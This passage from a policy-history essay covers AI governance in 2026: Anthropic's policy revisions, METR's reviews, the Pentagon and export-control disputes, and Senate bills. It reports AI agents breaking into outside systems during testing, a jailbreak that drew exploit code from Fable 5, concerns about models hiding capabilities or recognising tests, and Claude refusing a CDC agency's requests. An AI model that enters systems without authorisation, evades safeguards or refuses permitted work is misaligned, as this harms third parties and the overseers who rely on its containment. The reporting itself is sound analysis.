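Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and called this a clarification. Anthropic also reported that it had met two Roadmap goals, including one to launch ambitious research projects on security.

Version 3.2, on 29 April, addressed part of the complaint that Anthropic was assessing its own work. It allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team. Now it had to be able to substitute for scarce experts, of whom there might be only hundreds in the world. The new threshold therefore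 required a more capable model, but it also covered less destructive weapons, since the potential harm had to be only about as great as that of COVID-19 rather than "far beyond" it.

The most important revisions concerned the threshold for AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet it. In the first, models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double both the rate it would see without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

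Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding test, because it means making two years of normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years produce an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81, which the company would have to achieve in one year. Doubling the productivity of its researchers might not be enough, because progress also depends on computing power and other inputs.

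Version 3.4 also excluded a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI tools double the pace of research but a shortage of computing power halves it. The overall pace would stay the same, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The company would still depend on AI for much of its research, however, and would face the oversight difficulties that this brings.

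The same version reduced one internal check. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version hid too much. Now it had to show complete reports to at least 200 employees, and other cleared staff would receive a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. It also promised to tell the public, in general terms, when it had redacted a report.

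### METR's reviews

METR, whose work had helped inspire the first policy, became the main outside check on the new one. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied on a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models, and METR criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research considerably before fully automating it.

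The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, is much more elaborate. It bases its assessment of misaligned models on eight claims, for instance that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and lists weaknesses in the argument, such as that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that part for METR using only the internal report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any of it. It removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions, but a reviewer whose work the company can block lacks the independence that version 3.0 describes for a full external review.

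METR had much deeper access for its work on AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the research threshold, which serves as an early warning. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

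METR also estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast in October as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already.

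Outsiders could not check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The concern is legitimate, because details of how a company speeds up its research could intensify the race. But transparency was the main thing Anthropic offered in place of its promise to pause, and the redactions made it least available on the risk where it mattered most.

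### The threshold met in November

On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

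Counting forecasts makes sense because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind the improvement is already finished. But a finding based on forecasts is harder to check, and Zinner notes that the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

The finding triggered a set of measures that the policy lists as company plans, but not a pause. A stricter set remained a recommendation to the industry.

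| Danger | Anthropic's own plans | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or misuse | Ambitious security research, and internal tests that find more weaknesses than outside bounty hunters do | A strong argument that even users backed by leading states will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Insiders | Complete logs of critical development work, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems | A strong argument that staff with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not get significant help in causing one |
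| Misaligned models | Systematic assessments that look inside models and test the methods of auditing them | A strong argument that models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

Anthropic also planned to report its progress on these measures, subject to review by at least one outside party. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one of them, its internal testing goal, almost three months early on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties it had run on its biological-weapons safeguards. In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

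The old policy would have required more. Williams and Freund explain that the single research threshold in version 3.0 kept the definition of the higher of Anthropic's two earlier thresholds. Staff generally understood that level to require protection against state-backed attackers. Without that protection, the company would have had to pause or invoke its escape clause. The definition changed again in April and July, so it is not certain that the same evidence would have triggered the old promise. Still, within nine months of dropping the promise, Anthropic had come very close to the point at which it would have been hard to keep.

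Both sides can find support in this outcome. The crucial number was uncertain, with METR's range running from 1.3 to 3, and under the old policy a company's right to continue might have depended on the difference between 1.97 and 2. Anthropic may also have found it easier to admit that it had met the threshold because no pause would follow, which would fit Karnofsky's argument about incentives. But in November the new policy produced reports and research where the old one would have required the company to stop, as critics had predicted it would when the danger arrived.

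Three weeks later Anthropic began a more limited pause anyway. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had halted the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The 2023 promise had also covered training. A company that stops releasing models loses sales, but it can continue its research and keep its lead, so this pause does not contradict Anthropic's argument against stopping alone. Version 3.4, which leaves the company free to pause or resume releases, was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

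## Washington intervenes company by company, spring and summer 2026

After repealing federal AI safety rules in 2025, the Trump administration still had broad powers over individual companies. It could stop buying from them and restrict exports of their products. Between February and June 2026 it used both powers against Anthropic, first because officials thought the company's limits on military use were too strict, then because they thought its safeguards were too weak. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as an ad hoc system of interventions in single companies, with few published standards.

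### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. The limits were separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but no law required either.

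In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), it argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violated fundamental rights.

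On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to comply. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Congress created the supply chain risk label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, so applying it to Anthropic would conflict with treating Claude as essential under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on the same day, but this was probably a coincidence, since Karnofsky had begun pushing for that revision a year earlier.

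Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning a Pentagon under secretary emailed Dario Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement, because it applied only to the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

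Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and struck down the designation on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public. The officials had raised no concern about sabotage until the dispute reached the press, and they conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

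In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the second law. In its order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court said that Anthropic's refusal prompted Hegseth's decision. On 25 September the court voted two to one to uphold the designation and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*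 listed as still open in November.

### The restricted release of Mythos

On 7 April, while both cases were under way, Anthropic announced a new model called Mythos. It released the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity, through a new initiative called Project Glasswing. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, so a restricted release gives defenders a head start.

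Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April for talks that the company called "productive and constructive". According to press reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using Mythos at about that time. Some agencies were therefore seeking Anthropic's newest model while the Pentagon was removing the company's older ones as a security risk.

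The release counts against a strong version of the regulatory threat theory. Anthropic gave up sales of its most capable model when no federal rule required it to, six weeks after it dropped its promise to pause. But the restraint also had benefits unrelated to regulation. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the government, and the restraint gave it something the government wanted. It also protected Anthropic from blame for any attack that a general release might have made possible.

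### From a shelved order to a signed one

The White House prepared an executive order on advanced models in May. It invited leading AI executives to the signing but then abruptly postponed the event, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The draft would have given the government access to the most capable models for up to 90 days before a developer shared them with other partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days, according to a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

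Industry pressure was only one reason for the delay. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) also describes months of infighting within the government. Still, the maximum review period shrank by two thirds before any model had been reviewed.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tested models by agreement with developers before the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) overlooked this when it called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. The order mainly added classified tests, a role for the NSA in deciding which models needed attention, and a defined period of government access.

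### How the voluntary tests work

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design the testing framework with developers. The agencies finished it by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it, so the order remains the best public guide to how the tests work.

| Question | What the order provides | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
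| Which models? | "Covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities exceed a threshold on classified tests. The NSA's director decides | The threshold, and which models exceed it |
| How long before release? | Up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners" | When access begins if a model goes straight to the public |
| Who tests? | The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop the classified tests. Developers give access to "the Federal Government" | Which agency examines each model, and how large a part CAISI plays |
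| What follows a bad result? | No stated consequence | Whether officials would ask for a delay, and what they would do if the developer refused |

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to selected organisations, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, government access could begin on 2 August, 60 days before the public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a single day of access would also fit the wording.

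The tests also cover much less than the companies' own frontier safety frameworks. The order mentions only cyber capabilities, so a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or resist human control, without becoming a covered model. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn exactly how its model did, and outsiders will learn even less.

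A developer whose model does badly in testing could delay it, strengthen its safeguards, restrict it to trusted partners or release it anyway. The order grants no power to stop the release, and it expressly says that its testing provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence. But it leaves the government's other legal powers intact. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) notes that the order creates no safe harbour, which would guarantee that a company that cooperates will not face penalties for what the tests reveal. Anthropic's experience ten days after Trump signed the order showed how much this omission could matter.

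### The export-control action

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few Glasswing partners received it. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

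The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), citing Politico, adds that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary.

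Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. When the company repeated the exercise, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including rivals' models already on sale, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, blocking Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others could check the results. The government published no comparable evidence for its view.

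The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after nearly three weeks without it. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. He did not publish a test that other companies could use to tell whether their models were aligned in this sense.

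Anthropic added an automated filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. It also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, faster notice of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and computing power for joint research. These were new voluntary commitments, though Anthropic announced them on the day it regained permission to sell its product.

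Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. Because the directive treated access by a foreign customer in California as an export, it had the effect of a product recall in the American market. The government thus used export-control law to exercise a power over releases that the order of 2 June had disclaimed.

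### Penalties for a company's own limits

Under the law as it stood in November, the Pentagon could exclude a supplier from defence work after the supplier refused to lift its own safety limits. Lin's ruling prevented it from imposing the wider boycott that Hegseth had announced. Any customer may choose another vendor, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could too, but a ban on dealing with every military contractor would have been a much heavier penalty. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm.

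Penalties of this kind weaken the incentive to keep voluntary safeguards. In the earlier example of two developers, an expected loss of more than 3 was enough to stop one from dropping its safeguard alone. If keeping the safeguard also loses the developer 2 in government business, the expected loss from dropping it has to be more than 5 to stop it.

The Pentagon's concern was reasonable in principle. The appeals court majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Something slightly similar had happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In Lin's court, Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. That evidence does not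 fully address the appeals court's fear that the company might build refusals into a model beforehand. But any developer could do that, even one that had accepted every term the Pentagon proposed.

Anthropic kept its two limits, so the penalty did not achieve its immediate purpose. The penalty's effect on other companies is harder to see, because developers seldom announce a decision not to adopt a limit. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised such concerns. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned in a brief to the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the measures could discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's similar argument that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing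 the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

None of this shows that the government would punish a company for testing its models or delaying a release. The Pentagon objected to limits on its use of Claude, and such limits are a small part of what developers have promised.

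### Whether disclosure invites sanctions

Disclosure had mixed results for Anthropic. In April it told officials about Mythos's abilities before releasing the model, and the White House responded with talks about working together. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic let the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers examine the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. It also warned publicly that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The government still acted against Anthropic in June over a flaw that another company had found.

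The case gives developers and researchers reasons for caution, although it does not show that admitting a danger leads to punishment. Researchers who find a narrow flaw now know that if they report it, officials might take a product away from hundreds of millions of people. A rival might report a flaw for that reason. A company that searches hard for flaws in its own model will also create more documents that could alarm an official than one that barely looks. The June order contains nothing like the reduced fines that the US Environmental Protection Agency offers companies that report their own violations.

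Anthropic opened a programme for outsiders to submit jailbreaks and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating their severity. The draft scale has four criteria: how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on the third or fourth because it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

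A source told Axios (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*) that the government might not have used export controls if such a scale had existed. That seems plausible, but the companies drafting the scale also make the products it would be used to judge. If the government relied on it without experts of its own, it would let developers decide which of their products' flaws mattered.

### Unpredictable power and published rules

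The shutdown of Fable 5 was a far larger penalty than the $1 million fine for violating SB 53, and it fell on one company instead of the whole industry. For both reasons, it should be an effective deterrent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to have learned the lesson when he told CNBC in July that a developer needs to be confident in its safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

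But a penalty encourages care only if careful companies are much less likely to incur it. In the two-developer example, a 0.4 chance of a penalty of 10 kept both developers careful, because each earned 10 by keeping its safeguard and 9 by dropping it. Now suppose officials act so erratically that a careful developer has a 0.3 chance of the same penalty. Keeping the safeguard then earns 10 − 3 = 7, so the developer does better by dropping it and earning 9, even though the government has become more threatening.

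The Fable 5 case looks like erratic enforcement of this kind, if Anthropic's tests are sound. The company had doubled its staff working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch, and it lost its product over something that less protected models could also do. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

Discretion has advantages over a published rule. A company can design its product to pass a known test and ignore dangers that the test leaves out, and a rule written in June may be out of date by December. Officials who can act at once may also stop a dangerous model before a legislature has defined the danger. These advantages depend on officials being able to judge a model well. CAISI had a budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out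 its tasks under Trump's AI plan.

### Companies ask for rules

By late June some companies that had supported deregulation wanted a formal process. Technology billionaires had donated heavily to Trump's campaign after warning that Biden's safety policies would crush innovation. The Next Web reported that executives at frontier developers had told Politico that case-by-case intervention was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. One called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime".

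OpenAI's experience had added to their alarm. That month the administration pressed the company to limit the launch of its newest model, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based". He blamed the administration's earlier dismissal of AI risks, which had left it without experts or preparation. If Khan is right, the retreat from regulation helped cause the erratic intervention that followed. Biden's reporting duty would have given the government the results of developers' own tests, including tests of how easily users could bypass a model's safeguards.

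Companies wanted to know the requirements in advance and wanted their rivals to face the same ones. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said they hoped to avoid "an ad hoc process and a one-off license". They also feared that the White House might retaliate with export controls if they pressed too hard. A company in that position might make a voluntary commitment mainly to please officials and drop it when the officials or their priorities change.

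The companies differed in how strictly they wanted to be regulated. Lekas would have accepted a framework in either an executive order or a statute, and by early July companies were negotiating with the government over voluntary standards for releases. Anthropic went further and asked for binding rules that applied equally to all frontier developers. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. This request served Anthropic's own interests as well as safety, because a predictable rule would have protected it from another sudden shutdown.

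The administration defended its flexibility as a way to keep American developers ahead. In the June order, Trump promised to work closely with industry as AI capabilities evolved and to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". A White House spokesperson responded to the companies' complaints by citing faster permits for AI infrastructure and the effort to stop state regulation. Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, called the government's worries "100 percent legitimate" but thought officials were probably overreacting.

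Altman also called OpenAI's negotiations with the government "very productive" in July, a day after the company announced the wide release of GPT-5.6. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. That was consistent with a voluntary system, but it gave later developers no precedent to rely on.

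## Safety incidents and the White House accord, summer to autumn 2026

By early August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that AI models they were testing had reached computer systems outside their test environments. Over the next two months OpenAI twice stopped part of its training, leading developers called for the industry to slow down, and senators from both parties worked on binding rules. On 29 September Trump and six companies agreed to another voluntary pledge rather than binding rules.

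### Models that reached outside systems

In the best-known case, OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Autonomous agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI published its own account, including details of how the agents had coordinated.

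Another of OpenAI's cases involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. By 10 September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had reported an incident of its own (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). An Associated Press article published by ABC News, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), describes agents meddling with targets ranging from US government websites to healthcare data.

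California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but these three companies also disclosed incidents to the public. Mascellino lists no such disclosures from Google, xAI or Nvidia, the other three companies that signed the September pledge. They may have contained their models better, looked less hard for incidents, or published less. Ranking the six companies by the number of incidents they disclosed could therefore easily favor the least open ones.

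The known consequences for the three companies were light. OpenAI faced a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach by the end of September, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Neither Duball nor Mascellino mentions a fine or a government order against any of the three. In June, by contrast, the government had made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 for nearly three weeks over a flaw that the company's own tests also found in less capable models. A developer comparing the two episodes would have struggled to tell what conduct the government meant to punish.

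### OpenAI stops its own training

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Axios reported the decision in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. OpenAI paused more of its work on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

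In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI set out the rules under which it had resumed. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

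The staged review addresses a weakness in many earlier promises, which applied only when a company was about to release a model. The 2026 incidents happened during testing, so a review just before release would have come too late. How much the new reviews restrain OpenAI depends on who can overrule them. Under its 2025 framework, the chief executive could release a model against the advice of the company's safety group. If the chief executive can also overrule the new reviews, they would mainly add delay and a written record.

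OpenAI stopped training twice in six weeks, though no law required it to and its rivals were releasing models every few weeks. It had never made a promise as explicit as the one Anthropic dropped in February. The pauses are evidence that a company may restrain itself even when it doesn't expect a government to punish it.

This evidence is limited in several ways. OpenAI paused after its models had caused trouble, whereas a pause commitment is supposed to take effect beforehand. The company also chose when to pause, what to pause and when to resume. The September pause covered training but not sales. On 29 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and announced a new personal assistant and other products meant to make AI more independent, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Two months later,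 Anthropic stopped releasing new advanced models but did not promise to stop training them. Neither company paused both training and releases at once. A training pause is better suited to models that might escape during tests, and a release pause to models that customers might misuse.

A developer's own interests also favour caution about containment. In the earlier two-developer example, a company gained 3 if it alone dropped a safeguard. If dropping it also creates a 40% chance of an accident that costs the company 10 in lawsuits, lost customers and emergency repairs, the expected loss of 4 exceeds the gain, and the company keeps the safeguard even if no government is watching. A model that hacks another company exposes its developer to such costs, because the victim can identify the developer and sue. When someone uses a model to help make a weapon, the harm may not be traceable to the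 developer, so OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face incident is a poor guide to how it would handle that danger.

Developers also faced the threat of new rules, which polls, lawsuits and the approaching midterm elections had made more likely than in the spring. By 11 September, senators were discussing draft legislation that included a power to block unsafe models. The August pause came before the draft became public, so it is better evidence of restraint without law than the later case, but it was also smaller.

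### The warnings before the incidents

On the day of the developer conference, *The New York Times*, which had seen company emails, reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary, staff had raised concerns about the models' cybersecurity, and executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate or enhanced security checks.

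A warning that later proves right does not by itself show that executives were reckless. Staff at a large developer may raise many concerns in a year, most of them about problems that never occur, and reporters writing after an accident will naturally focus on the warning that proved right. Judging OpenAI's decisions fairly would require knowing how many similar warnings it received and how it treated the others. The emails are still relevant to voluntary restraint, because the same leaders who declined to slow down when warned of the danger stopped for eleven days after the accident happened. Outsiders could not have pressed for an earlier pause, because they did not know about the warnings.

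Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay did not leave it short of money.

### Developers call for a slowdown

In September an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping human control. ABC News reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then also called for a slowdown. Amodei, the most prominent advocate of a slower pace, said that AI carried "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

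Because of the collective action problem, a developer may want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone. Its call for a general slowdown is therefore believable even if it continues to race. However, a company can make that call without changing anything about its own work.

Some critics thought the executives had other motives. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and voters had turned against data centres, so a show of responsibility might have pleased investors and politicians. OpenAI's political spending does not suggest a single-minded campaign for strict rules. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But OpenAI had argued in *A blueprint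 for a federal framework* that the federal government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in weapons of mass destruction. Those capabilities give a developer a substantial reason to want the government involved, whatever it thinks of a particular bill.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said that slowing AI development would be good. Trump did not share these concerns. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose". PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington".

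### The bills in the Senate

Several senators had tried to pass laws in response to the alarm. The proposal with the best chance of passing was a draft by John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) sets out the draft's terms, which Reuters had obtained from Senate aides and others close to the negotiations.

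The draft would have placed a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under state laws such as SB 53, a developer that follows a weak framework has complied, but under a duty of care a court could find the framework itself inadequate. The draft would also have let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court, and would have overridden state AI laws.

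A power to block releases would address the main reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its promise to pause. If the government could hold back any company's dangerous model, a careful developer would not have to worry that a careless one would take its place, at least within the United States. But the power, as Stan describes it, applied to releases, so it would not have stopped a model from reaching outside systems during testing, which is how the summer's incidents happened. The duty of care might have covered that danger, depending on how the senators defined catastrophic risk. Cruz wrote that the talks were about biological and nuclear threats.

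The negotiations faltered within weeks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go, including one over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. On the morning of 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he wanted to proceed but that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". A committee vote would have to wait until the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

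In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, proposed the Secure AI Development Act. It would have required government testing of the most advanced models before deployment and created a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, which avoids a debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

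Cruz's objection meant that the Senate left Washington without voting on the subject. It does not show how many senators opposed Warner's bill, or that Cruz opposed all legislation, since he was negotiating another text. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had been pressing congressional leaders since mid-September for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

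The House was no quicker to act. Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports. Johnson instead appeared with Trump and the executives at the White House, where he promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

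None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democratic majorities may help them, but the president could still veto a bill that passes.

### The accord of 29 September

Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House on the day that Everett and Gold reported the impasse and Cruz blocked Warner's bill. Afterwards he published a pledge that he and executives of six companies had signed. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

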